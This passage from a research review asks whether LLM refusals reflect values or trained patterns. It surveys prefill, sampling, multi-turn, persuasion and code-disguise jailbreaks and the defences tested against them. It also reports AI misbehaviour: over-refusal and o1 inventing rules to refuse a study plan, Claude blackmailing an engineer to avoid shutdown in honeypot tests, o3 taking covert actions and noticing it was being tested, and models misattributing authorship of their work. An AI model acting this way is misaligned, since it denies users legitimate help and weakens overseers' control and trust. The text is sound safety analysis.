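Chua and colleagues tried to repair that link through training. Their method, HARC, works on the harm and refusal directions in the model's activations. For each direction $v$ and the matching activations $h$ on a harmful request, it adds a penalty of

$$\max\big(0,\; m - \cos(h, v)\big)$$

with $m = 0.5$. The penalty disappears once the activations point far enough along the direction. On harmless requests, the method penalises any positive alignment with either direction. It applies these penalties both before the answer and over its first 32 tokens, and further terms teach explicit refusals and keep ordinary answers close to the original model's.

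Chua and colleagues had a judge rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, then subtracted 1 from the average and divided by 4 to get a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 could mean that half of the answers were fully harmful or that all of them were moderately harmful, so these scores are not comparable with attack success rates elsewhere.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Persuasion score | Code disguise score | Harmless XSTest requests refused (%) |
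|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.655 | 0.350 | 10.9 |
| Refusals only | 0.037 | 0.455 | 23.9 |
| Refusals, ordinary answers protected | 0.130 | 0.390 | 6.5 |
| Full HARC | 0.010 | 0.290 | 3.5 |

On this model, plain refusal training removed most of the harm from persuasion but more than doubled over-refusal. Coupling the two directions helped mainly by combining strong protection with fewer false refusals. The coupling had a larger effect on Qwen-2.5-7B, where the persuasion score fell from 0.728 to 0.275 after training on refusals only, and to 0.040 with full HARC.

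Code disguise was much harder to stop. Llama had shown little sign of recognising these requests as harmful before it answered, so the training had little to connect to a refusal. Training on ordinary harmful requests may not have taught the model to recognise the same requests when they were written as code. This explanation is more likely than one Chua and colleagues also give, that the training signal fades when activations are nearly at right angles to the two directions. The gradient of $\cos(h, v)$ in their penalty with respect to $h$ has length $\sin\theta / \lVert h \rVert$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $v$, so for a given size of $h$ it is greatest at a right angle.

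Larger models showed the same pattern, with more over-refusal. On Qwen-2.5-72B, HARC reduced the persuasion score from 0.647 to 0.095, but the refusal rate on the second set of harmless requests rose from 2.7 to 14.8 per cent. Chua and colleagues designed HARC to resist attacks made through the prompt, and they report no results for prefills or sampling. They did find that retraining on about 160 harmful examples was enough to break the protection.

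*ShallowDefend* started from semantic attacks too, but also tested some structural ones. Its model writes an assessment and a decision before each reply. The researchers trained it on equal numbers of harmless conversations and conversations that spread a harmful request over several turns. In one version, the model earned a reward whenever its last decision matched the conversation's label, harmful or harmless, and a reply followed. If no reply had been required, the model could have earned the full reward on harmful conversations by writing only "refuse".

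With this reward, the average share of safe answers across five sets of multi-turn attacks rose from 59.9 to 90.4 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1 to 93.4 per cent on Qwen3-8B. Attacks written by people were the hardest to resist, and Llama answered only 58.5 per cent of them safely. Both models also refused many more harmless requests. On XSTest, the share refused rose from 10.0 to 20.4 per cent for Llama and from 7.2 to 26.4 per cent for Qwen, and in another set both models refused more than half. The researchers call this "somewhat higher over-refusal", which understates the increase.

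To find out what the training had changed, the researchers overwrote the models' decision to refuse or comply. When they forced a decision to refuse, even the untrained models always gave a safe reply. When they forced a decision to comply, the untrained models gave many harmful answers, but the trained models stayed much safer. The training had therefore changed the replies as well as the decision.

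They then forced a refusal decision and placed the opening of a harmful answer after it. In the untrained models, a few tokens of this prefill removed most of the safety. Training against multi-turn attacks gave Llama some protection. It resisted short prefills, then weakened gradually as they grew longer. The training gave Qwen hardly any protection against prefills, even though Qwen had gained more than Llama against the attacks it trained on.

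Changes to the sampling settings almost never turned a trained model's refusal into compliance. Sampling had little effect on the untrained models either. With 12 samples per request, no version gave a harmful answer to more than 9 per cent of the requests, so there was little for the training to improve.

### Defences built for suffixes

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested how well six existing defences stop semantic attacks. These defences are programs that alter or check a request before it reaches the model, or monitor the conversation, without changing the model's weights. The audit used six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters and produced 13,800 records. Its 100 single-turn attacks were all fluent text, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios.

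One defence makes several copies of a request, changes random characters in each and takes a majority vote over the answers. In its original tests, enough random changes reduced the success rate of suffixes to below 1 per cent, because a suffix stops working when a few characters change. The defence did not lower the average success rate of semantic attacks across the six models, which was 13.3 per cent without it and 15.2 per cent with it, because a role-play scenario still makes sense with a few typing errors. A filter that looks for statistically unusual text detected none of the semantic attacks in 3,000 records, since they read like ordinary requests.

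On Microsoft's Phi-4, the character changes raised attack success from 24 to 38 per cent. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise disturbs the surface wording that triggers a borderline model's refusals. That would fit the evidence that refusal depends partly on familiar wording, but the increase could be due to chance. Its p-value was about 0.03 and was not corrected for the 30 combinations of model and defence in the study.

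Another result suggests that the figures vary considerably for other reasons. One defence deletes the end of a request only to check whether a safety filter flags the rest. It can block a request, but it should not make an unblocked one more likely to succeed. Yet attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 11 per cent of the time with this defence and never without it. Differences between runs, or mistakes by the automated judge, may cause changes nearly as large as the rise on Phi-4.

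Protection against one kind of semantic attack also failed to carry over to another. Without any defence, four of the models refused all 100 single-turn attacks. When the attacker split a request over four turns, the same models complied in 5.0 to 75.7 per cent of conversations, even with a monitor designed for such attacks. The monitor flagged 12.1 per cent of the successful attacks and 15.1 per cent of the other conversations, so a flag did not indicate that an attack had succeeded. The audit did not otherwise measure over-refusal.

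The audit is only indirect evidence about the two classes. A suffix changes the request, so the audit mostly compares two ways of changing it. Because these defences do not change the model's weights, their failures show how the attack texts differ, not what a model learned from safety training.

### One weakness or two?

The next table lists the main results, with success rates in per cent before and after each defence. An empty cell means the study's main results include no such test. Over-refusal is measured on XSTest unless otherwise noted in the cell.

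| Defence and model | Prefill | Sampling | Suffix | Natural-language attack | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples, Llama 2 7B, Qi and colleagues | 42.1 → 2.8 | 84.3 → 1.0 | 65.6 → 19.0 | | |
| Recovery examples, Gemma 2 9B, Zhang and colleagues | 99.6 → 41.9 | | Tested, shown in a chart | 92 → 94 | 14.0 → 12.8 |
| Any-Depth probe, Gemma 2 9B, Zhang and colleagues | 99.6 → 0.0 | | above 50 → 2, all four attacks | same figure | 0.4 wrongly flagged |
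| Adversarial training, Llama 2 7B, Lyu and colleagues | 80.4 → 11.0 | | 34.5 → 2.5 | 7.5 → 1.0 | |
| Examples in the prompt, Vicuna 7B, Xue and colleagues | 90 → 10 | | | 100 → 72–78, with prefill | Higher in most models |
| Decision before reply, Llama 3.1 8B, *ShallowDefend* | Some resistance, fades with length | At most 9, before and after | | 40.1 → 9.6, multi-turn | 10.0 → 20.4 |
| HARC, Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues | | | | 65.5 → 1.0, persuasion score | 10.9 → 3.5 |
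| Character changes, Phi-4 14B, Pratap and colleagues | | | | 24 → 38 | |

The results slightly favour at least two separate weaknesses over one. Recovery examples helped greatly against both prefills and sampling attacks, which is good evidence that those two share a cause. But in the clearest tests across the classes, little or no protection carried over. On Gemma 2, training that restored many refusals after a prefill did nothing against paraphrasing, and on Qwen3, training that stopped most multi-turn attacks added little resistance to a prefill. The positive results on Llama 2 are weaker evidence, because over-refusal increased in one study and wasn't measured in the other.

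Two classes of jailbreak may also be too few. Training a model to recover from a harmful opening only partly helped it recover from harmful text later in the answer, and HARC stopped persuasion but not code disguise. However, a failed transfer does not prove that two attacks have separate causes, because training can teach a narrow response to a general problem. For example, recovery examples block a prefill but are less effective when an attacker can suppress refusal words throughout the answer.

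The rows are hard to compare because the studies used different requests, judges and definitions of success. The baselines also differ. Lyu and colleagues' "before" figures come from a model with extra refusal training for prefills, but from the original model for the other attacks. Most of the semantic attacks came from fixed collections or scripts that did not adapt to the defence, so an attacker who knew about the defence might do better than the table suggests.

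A fairer test would give one copy of a model only plain refusals, another copy recovery examples, and a third a repair based on semantic attacks. A fourth could learn the reasons for refusing. Researchers would adjust the training until all the copies refused the same share of harmless requests, then try both classes of attack on each, with the same harmful requests and the same judge. If both classes exploit the same weakness, each repair should work about as well against the other class as against its own.

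## Does teaching a model the reasons for refusing produce something deeper?

Ordinary refusal training shows a model examples of refusals without explaining why the requests are harmful. The model may learn the wrong rule, such as refusing any question that contains the word "kill". Developers have tried to prevent this by adding reasons to the training data. Some train a model to recall a written policy and apply it before answering. Others train it to explain each judgement, or train it on documents that set out principles and why they matter.

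If the value view is right, teaching a model the reasons for refusing should help, because one reason applies to many requests. A model that refuses to help with a poisoning because someone would die has the same reason to refuse when the request is in the past tense or a cipher. But a reason is also text, and a model could learn to write it in familiar situations just as it learned to write "I cannot".

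### Explanations instead of stock refusals

The smallest such change is to reword the refusals. Kim and Kim found that stock refusal phrases make a model refuse more harmless requests. They also tested their models on four jailbreak benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B failed 25 per cent of the time on average after training on stock phrases alone, 20 per cent after training on explanations alone, and 21 per cent after training on both. The figures for Mistral 7B were 27, 15 and 16 per cent.

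Adding an explanation therefore made both models somewhat harder to jailbreak, and dropping the stock phrase made little difference. Some of the gain could have come from length, since an explanation gives the model several sentences to learn from instead of the one in a stock phrase.

The content of the explanation mattered too. Kim and Kim compared explanations that named the harmful act, such as counterfeiting money, with generic ones that called it "this kind of behavior". After training on the specific explanations, Llama complied with 80 per cent of one set of harmless requests that look dangerous and 72 per cent of another. After training on the generic ones, it complied with 66 and 60 per cent. Compliance with harmful requests rose slightly, to at most 5 per cent for Llama and 8 per cent for Mistral. A generic explanation fits every harmful request, so a model can learn to write it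 without identifying what is wrong with any of them. The specific explanations seem to have taught the models more about which part of a request determines whether it is harmful.

### Consulting a written policy

In December 2024 OpenAI described a more ambitious method, which it had used on its o1 models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) points out that earlier methods, including RLHF, used a company's safety rules only to label or score training examples, so the model never learned the rules themselves. Deliberative alignment teaches them in four steps:

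1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They give it safety-related requests together with the relevant rules, and collect its reasoning and answers. A reward model that can see the rules filters out the poor ones.
3. They delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains, so it has to learn to recall the rules and reason about them without seeing them.
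4. They use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with the same reward model scoring the results.

In OpenAI's main example, o1 receives a request in a simple cipher. In its reasoning, the model decodes the text, recognises that the user is trying to trick it, and recalls a rule against helping people break the law. It then refuses. This directly addresses mismatched generalisation, because the reasoning turns the unusual text back into a plain request that the model can already judge. The model can therefore resist more attacks without caring more about harm.

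In the o1 system card, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier model that does not reason before answering. On a set of difficult harmful requests, GPT-4o answered safely 71 per cent of the time and o1 92 per cent. Over-refusal did not increase, as o1 answered 94 per cent of the harmless requests in XSTest and GPT-4o answered 92 per cent. OpenAI also reported large gains against known jailbreaks, especially on StrongREJECT, where it scored each model against the most effective tenth of attacks on each request.

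These comparisons don't isolate the effect of teaching the rules, because the two models differ in many ways and o1 also received OpenAI's earlier kind of refusal training. The attacks were also easier than they might have been because, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Deliberative Alignment*, people had essentially designed them to beat models without this training. An outside evaluation, *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), found o1 relatively safe but still vulnerable, particularly to some encoded requests.

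The system card also describes a case in which o1's reasoning led to a mistaken refusal. A user asked for help with a study plan, apparently for a university application. o1 reasoned that this would be a form of academic cheating and refused because it concluded that it was not allowed to help, although no such rule existed. OpenAI also had another model check about 102,000 responses from o1-preview, an earlier version. The checking model flagged 91 responses, fewer than 1 in 1,000, in which o1-preview had invented a policy and withheld information to comply with it.

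Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that deliberative alignment mostly improves a model's knowledge of the rules, which is different from following them in the way their writers would want. It helps a well-meaning model avoid mistakes, but a model with bad aims would only get better at pursuing them within the rules. OpenAI's results can't refute this objection because they only measure whether the model follows a content policy.

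### What the method leaves in place

Later work extended the approach to other models. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* trained models on refusals together with reasoning that follows written guidelines, and reported better resistance to unfamiliar attacks. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) proposed Answer-Then-Check, which also has the model reason about safety before giving a final answer.

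The most detailed evidence on depth comes from Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. They used the reasoning of 7 larger or more capable "teacher" models to train 6 "student" models that did not previously reason. The students learned to reason about safety, but still gave some harmful answers. Pathmanathan and Huang then drew eight answers to each request. Many of the requests that had received a harmful answer when the model answered only once got a safe answer more than half of the time. For these requests, the training had changed the odds of a safe answer but had not made one certain.

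They then compared each student with the same model before this training. Harmful answers stayed closer to what the earlier model would have written, as measured by KL divergence. The difference was clearer in the activations. If $h_{\text{after}}$ and $h_{\text{before}}$ are the two models' activations at the last token of an answer, their similarity is

$$\frac{h_{\text{after}} \cdot h_{\text{before}}}{\lVert h_{\text{after}} \rVert \, \lVert h_{\text{before}} \rVert}$$

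Harmful answers tended to have higher similarity. Choosing the answer with the lowest similarity out of eight reduced attack success by an average of 28 to 35 per cent on three benchmarks, whereas choosing at random made almost no difference. Choosing by similarity also lowered scores on mathematics and general knowledge tests by about 8 and 11 per cent respectively.

Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the harmful answers come from the original model, whose tendencies the training hid but did not replace. That is plausible, but the measurement would look much the same whether or not they are right, because the training taught the students a new way of writing safe answers, and those answers should therefore differ most from what the original model would produce. The stronger evidence is that the same student, given the same request, sometimes reasons its way to a refusal and sometimes doesn't.

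### Do ordinary refusals depend on reasoning?

Training on reasons would be less useful if models already reasoned about harm when they refused. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do by damaging a model's ability to reason. They trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Some probes were trained to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones, and others to distinguish true answers to reasoning problems from false ones.

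In Llama-2-7B-Chat and a Mistral model, the safety probes were nearly 100 per cent accurate at every layer. The reasoning probes were close to chance (50 per cent) for the first 11 layers and rose to only a little over 60 per cent in later layers. Hu and colleagues then switched off the 10 per cent of attention heads in those first 11 layers whose reasoning probes had been most accurate. The accuracy of the reasoning probes fell to near chance throughout the network, while that of the safety probes stayed near 100 per cent. Hu and colleagues conclude that refusals are superficial because they don't depend on reasoning.

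The result supports a narrower claim, that the models could still separate safe from unsafe text. The probes don't show how the models used that information. Hu and colleagues say that benchmark tests of the damaged models' behaviour led to the same conclusion. But the two tasks also differ greatly in difficulty. If nearly every head carries the safety signal, removing a few could hardly erase it, whatever the model uses it for. A control that switched off the same number of random heads would also help, since the heads the researchers chose had scored little better than chance.

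A quick judgement can still reflect real values. Most people can tell that burglary is wrong without working through an argument. The more important question is whether the judgement stays the same when a request is reworded, and Hu and colleagues provide more direct evidence on this. They trained four base models on safety examples with and without step-by-step reasoning, then tested them on 20 types of jailbreak. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the four models. The last column shows the results after adding the further training that gives the paper its name.

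| Form of the request | Examples without reasoning | Examples with reasoning | Reasoning, then alignment-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 33.5 | 11.8 | 3.3 |
| Changed writing style | 25.5 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| Persuasion | 6.9 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Encoding | 3.5 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Other languages | 33.6 | 7.1 | 2.0 |

Reasoning helped most against harmful requests in other languages, where only the form is new. It helped least against persuasion, and in two of the four models it made persuasion slightly more successful. This set was a weak test of persuasion, though. Even before any safety training, the persuasive requests succeeded only 16 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for direct ones, which left little room for improvement.

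Alignment-weighted DPO addresses a problem that Hu and colleagues noticed in the models trained to reason. In about 15 per cent of failures, the reasoning and the answer disagreed. Either sound reasoning led to a harmful answer, or bad reasoning led to a safe one. Their method therefore scores the two parts separately:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{d_r}{d_r + d_a}\,\mathcal{L}_r + \frac{d_a}{d_r + d_a}\,\mathcal{L}_a$$

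Here $\mathcal{L}_r$ and $\mathcal{L}_a$ are the DPO losses for the reasoning and the answer, and $d_r$ and $d_a$ are the gaps in harmfulness between the rejected and preferred versions of each. If the gap is 1 point for the reasoning and 3 points for the answer, the answer's loss gets three quarters of the weight.

The low figures in the last column are not good evidence that reasons are necessary. On Llama-3.1-8B, training on safety examples without reasoning, followed by standard DPO, reduced the average attack success rate to 1.0 per cent, and the full reasoning method reduced it to 0.8 per cent. On Mistral the rates were further apart, at 3.8 and 0.9 per cent, mostly because of requests in other languages. The main results measure usefulness with general-knowledge questions, so they don't show how many harmless requests each model refused.

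Hu and colleagues also report that the model stayed safe under an attack that prompts it to skip its reasoning. This means the model could refuse without writing out its reasons. Training on reasons may have changed its immediate judgement, or much of the benefit may have come from ordinary training on safe answers.

### Reasoning that leads away from a refusal

Reasoning can also work against safety. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied aligned models that developers had trained further to reason about mathematics, science or code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 per cent of the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, and afterwards to between 60 and 95 per cent. The judge counted even mildly harmful answers, which raises the later figures, but it applied the same standard to the earlier ones.

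The requests contained no jailbreak attempt. In many cases the model supplied the excuse itself. Asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and then helped. Other models assumed that a question was hypothetical or for a story. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and found it in 20 to 60 per cent of the harmful answers, depending on the model. An attacker might offer the same false contexts in a semantic attack. The new training data for one of the models contained no phrases of this kind, so that model had not simply copied them.

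In more than 85 per cent of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in its reasoning, then found a way round that judgement. When Yong and Bach asked the models to classify the requests, the models labelled 95 to 99 per cent unsafe. The written reasoning is better evidence than these labels that the models recognised harm, because every request was harmful and a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100 per cent.

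To test whether the excuses had any effect, Yong and Bach stopped one model, s1.1-7B, at each self-jailbreaking sentence and had it write a different one. They compared its activations along two directions, one for compliance and one for perceived harm.

| Next sentence in the reasoning | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Replacement | −0.2 | +0.1 |

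The excuse therefore made the model more inclined to comply and weakened its harm signal. Raising that signal again right after the excuse restored many refusals. This complicates the recognition-without-control view, because the model recognised the harm at first and its own reasoning then weakened that recognition. A prefill, by contrast, leaves the model's reading of the request unchanged.

Yong and Bach repaired most of the damage by retraining the model from the same starting point, adding as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety to 1,000 science and mathematics examples. The retrained model refused more than 95 per cent of the harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. Yet about 37 per cent of its safe answers still contained self-jailbreaking, in which the model wrote the excuses but did not act on them.

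### Teaching principles outside the chat window

The strongest evidence that teaching a model reasons generalises comes from research on a different problem. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Anthropic's models from misbehaving when they act as autonomous agents. In their main tests, which they call honeypots, a model can achieve its goal by acting unethically. For example, a model at a fictional company could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

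Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the model declined to misbehave in similar scenarios reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the model discussing its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data.

They then tried training data quite unlike the test. In these conversations, the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, and has no tools or stake of its own. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the best earlier result, which had taken 85 million. It also improved behaviour on a separate, broader assessment more than training on the honeypots had. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer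 kind of training.

This effect depended on the last step of preparing the data, in which a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on conversations on the same subject without that step gave a misbehaviour rate of 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training. The rewriting may have improved the advice in several ways at once, so the experiment does not prove that the reasons alone made the difference.

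In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, on realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, a model trained on documents about aligned AI scored much the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AI. The companies used different models, documents and tests, so the method may work only under some conditions.

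Other results from OpenAI's models are mixed. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes teaching o3 a policy against covert actions, such as lying or hiding that it has broken a rule. On 26 evaluations unlike the training data, the rate of such actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent. But part of the drop probably came from the model noticing that it was being tested, and later training on other skills weakened the gains.

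Kutasov and colleagues studied harmful things a model does in pursuit of a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer. In a jailbreak, the model instead helps a user who asks for harm. They say that training directly on similar cases is sensible for a narrow problem, such as a specific jailbreak. Their results show that teaching principles can change behaviour in situations far from the training examples, but not that it would stop a prefill or a persuasive request.

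### Is broad generalisation the mark of a value?

Supporters of the value view can point out that training the model on conversations in which it advised other people also made it behave better when it had to act for itself. The training examples contained no comparable action for it to copy. A general disposition against harming people would explain the improvement.

The reply is that reasoning is also output, which a model can learn as a pattern. The pattern could be quite abstract, such as listing the options and rejecting any that deceive or injure someone, and it would then also appear in new situations. The mismatches between reasoning and answers support this reply, as do o1's invented policies. If a model can write sound reasons and then give a harmful answer, its ability to write them is poor evidence that it holds a value.

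However, written reasoning affects a model's answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* calls it "load-bearing" in current models because they think less well without it, and Yong and Bach could change a model's internal readings by replacing one sentence of its reasoning. Their repaired model is harder to interpret. Its refusals may have become independent of its reasoning, like a stock response, or it may have had a disposition to avoid harm strong enough to override a bad excuse, as a person with firm values would have. Since 50 examples were enough, the training more likely restored the model's existing tendency to refuse than taught it a new value.

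If a pattern of reasoning reliably guided behaviour away from harm in new situations, it would be the kind of disposition the value view describes. Calling the reasoning a pattern therefore counts against that view only where the pattern fails in a way that concern about harm should not. Kutasov and colleagues found one such failure in Claude Sonnet 4, before the new training. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The name does not affect who would be harmed, so at least part of the model's good behaviour depended on the character it was playing.

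## Does a successful attack show that a value was missing?

A successful attack shows that a model has trained refusals but no values only if a model with a real disposition to avoid harm would have refused under the same conditions. Discussions of jailbreaks often assume that it would have, but how reasonable this assumption is depends on the attack. A prefill takes the first words of the answer out of the model's control, and a reworded request may give the model false information. People with sound values can also do harm when someone forces or deceives them.

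### The case that refusals are only output

The most general form of the output-pattern view goes back to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). According to this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a base model, so the team collected 1,000 prompts and answers.

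Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, apply a similar idea to RLHF. They cite studies of reasoning models in which reinforcement learning changed how often a model used its existing abilities but added no new ones. They argue by analogy that safety training makes a model more likely to produce refusals, which it could already write, but doesn't remove its ability to write harmful answers. They also argue that the refusals are unlikely to carry over to attacks that differ from the training examples. In a small test on an open OpenAI model, they found that combining attack techniques could succeed more often than using one alone.

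Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, describe what such a change might look like inside the network. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on two general preference datasets, then compared its final-layer activations $h$ on new prompts before and after. The shift was almost the same for every prompt:

$$h_{\text{DPO}}(x) \approx h_{\text{base}}(x) + v$$

The individual shifts pointed in nearly the same direction as their average $v$, with cosine similarities in the high 0.9s. Adding a vector of this kind to the base model's activations made its answers look more aligned, and subtracting $v$ from the trained model's activations nearly restored the base model's behaviour. Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model how to behave, not what to believe.

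Together, these arguments make a strong case. If training only has to make an existing kind of text more likely in familiar situations, we don't need to assume the model has a value to explain its refusals.

### A small change can have general effects

The weak point of the case is that it measures the size of the change, whereas the output-pattern and value views disagree about what a refusal depends on. Suppose the equation from *D-STEER* held exactly, and that the model's preference for refusing over complying were a score $w \cdot h$. After training, the score would be

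$$w \cdot h_{\text{base}}(x) + w \cdot v$$

The second term is the same for every request, so any difference in how the trained model treats two requests must come from the first term, which the base model already computed. Suppose the base model's score is −1 for harmful requests and −8 for harmless ones, and training adds 4 to both. The probability of refusing rises from 27 to 95 per cent for harmful requests, but only from 0.03 to about 2 per cent for harmless ones.

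Adding this one number gives the model a fairly general disposition to refuse harmful requests if the base model's score tracks harm in any wording. If the score tracks alarming words instead, the model gets a habit of refusing requests that contain them. A small, uniform and reversible change is therefore compatible with either view.

The same reply works against Shida and colleagues. A locksmith who would never burgle a house still knows how to, so a surviving ability isn't evidence of a missing value. Their stronger claim, that refusals won't generalise, doesn't follow from the fact that training redistributes probability, because whether they do depends on which features of a request the redistribution follows.

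The evidence in *D-STEER* is also compatible with changes specific to each request. When a shift has a similarity of 0.97 to $v$, the part at right angles to $v$ is still about a quarter as long as the whole shift. Raina and colleagues also show that the training gradient points the same way at many positions around one activation, but their formula guarantees this for a single pair of preferred and rejected tokens, so the result doesn't show that different pairs share a direction. They measured general properties such as toxicity and truthfulness, but not resistance to jailbreaks.

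In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) call the superficial alignment hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". They found that performance in mathematics, coding and other skills keeps improving with more training examples. Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that some supporters count training examples, others count the parameters that have to change, and others show what a base model can do with no retraining. Critics have also interpreted the undefined terms in their own way.

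Most of this argument is about skills, which are a poor guide to refusals. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) is more relevant. It isolates the part of alignment that it counts as superficial knowledge and gives only that part to a base model. This was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but not for mathematics or truthful answers. The hypothesis may therefore be nearly right about refusals but wrong about alignment as a whole. Safety benchmarks are an easy standard, though, since Qi and colleagues nearly passed one by giving a base model five words of a refusal.

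### Words the model did not choose

A defender of the value view can argue that the words an attacker writes into an answer (a prefill) reveal nothing about the model's dispositions, just as a statement read at gunpoint reveals nothing about a hostage's opinions. A fairer test is what the model does once it can choose its own words.

Many models continue with a harmful answer after the prefilled text ends. Llama-2-7B-Chat did so after 57 per cent of the longest prefills, and it wrote most of each answer itself. The prefill forces only the opening of the answer, so it hardly excuses the rest. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the failure either, because a prefill leaves the model's interpretation of the request intact.

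The comparison is unfair to the model in one respect, because a hostage knows about the gun, while a model computes the same probabilities whoever wrote the earlier tokens. The model is more like a person who finds a half-finished letter in their own handwriting and can't remember writing it. They might assume they had a good reason to write it, but if the letter explained how to poison a neighbour, most people would stop. Finishing it would do the same harm whoever had started it, so a disposition to avoid harm should not depend on knowing that someone else wrote the opening.

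The words inserted by a prefill stay in the context, and Kwon's experiments show that they strongly influence what follows. One could therefore deny that the model is free after a prefill. But anyone who argues this has to accept that the model's disposition doesn't control its answer under those conditions, which is what the recognition-without-control view holds.

When a changed sampling rule picks an unlikely opening, the tokens that follow are about as informative as those that follow a prefill. Logit tampering can block refusals throughout the answer, so a failure to refuse under that attack is the weakest evidence that a value was missing.

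### Can a model tell that text was inserted?

If a model can tell that it didn't write a prefill, it might recover from a harmful one because it suspects tampering, which has little to do with harm. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested how well models can recognise prefills they didn't write. A model that abandons a harmful prefill may just be reacting to its content, so the team used trivial preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games.

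They wrote 1,527 questions of this kind and kept those on which a model gave the same answer to all seven rewordings. For Claude Opus 4.5, that left 652. They then inserted text arguing for the option the model did not prefer. They counted the model as detecting the insertion if, when asked afterwards, it said some of its earlier text was not its own, and as resisting it if its final answer moved away from the inserted preference.

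Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 per cent of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged an untouched answer. Detection often occurred without resistance, or resistance without detection, as these percentages of its trials show.

| Where the text was inserted | Flagged it but kept to it | Abandoned it without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the answer | 28 | 12 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 11 | 25 |
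| An earlier answer in the conversation | 4 | 28 |

The first row is closest to an ordinary prefill attack. Opus 4.5 flagged at most 35 per cent of the insertions, so it must have kept to the inserted preference in at least four fifths of the cases it flagged. Recognising a prefill is therefore not enough to make a model abandon it. But this is weak evidence about harmful prefills, because recommending the wrong kind of game harms nobody.

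Detection and resistance depended on different cues. When another model had reworded the inserted text, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it were almost five times as high, but resistance hardly changed. Whether the text opposed the model's own preference had a very large effect on resistance and a much smaller one on detection. Part of the effect on resistance comes from how resistance is defined, because a model can resist text that matches its preference only by giving up that preference.

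A model could in principle detect tampering from how rarely it would write the same text itself. Suppose it starts a harmful answer to a certain request once in 1,000 tries, and someone inserts such an opening in one conversation in 100. A harmful opening is then about ten times as likely to have been inserted as to have been written by the model. The three Claude models in the study seem to have relied less on this kind of clue than on writing style.

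These results make it harder to interpret a model's recovery from a harmful prefill. When the inserted text was in its reasoning, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference 49 per cent of the time, although nothing was at stake. A model that abandons a harmful prefill may also just be returning to its usual answer, whatever the subject. But returning to that answer after several sentences of opposing text takes more than a reflex tied to the opening words. It is some evidence of a stable preference, which is part of what the value view requires.

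A failure to recover is easier to interpret in models that don't notice insertions. Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost no insertions, and most often kept to the inserted preference. Most published prefill attacks also used open models. If those models are similar, they gave harmful answers because they treated the inserted opening as their own and finished it, not because they noticed the tampering and continued anyway.

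Wang and colleagues also inserted earlier turns in which the assistant took harmful actions, and Opus 4.5 denied having written 88 per cent of them. The researchers had no real examples of Opus 4.5 behaving this badly to use as a control, so the denials may be a reaction to the content. In one conversation, the inserted text showed the assistant boasting about committing fraud. When asked to continue, Opus 4.5 refused and said that these were not things it would say. That answer could come from a concern about harm or from a learned description of how Claude normally talks.

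Such denials can also have trivial causes. On programming tasks, some models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work, and Opus 4.6 denied producing most of its successful work. In one case, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags that affected the results. When the researchers asked models only to continue a conversation with a replaced turn, almost none mentioned the replacement.

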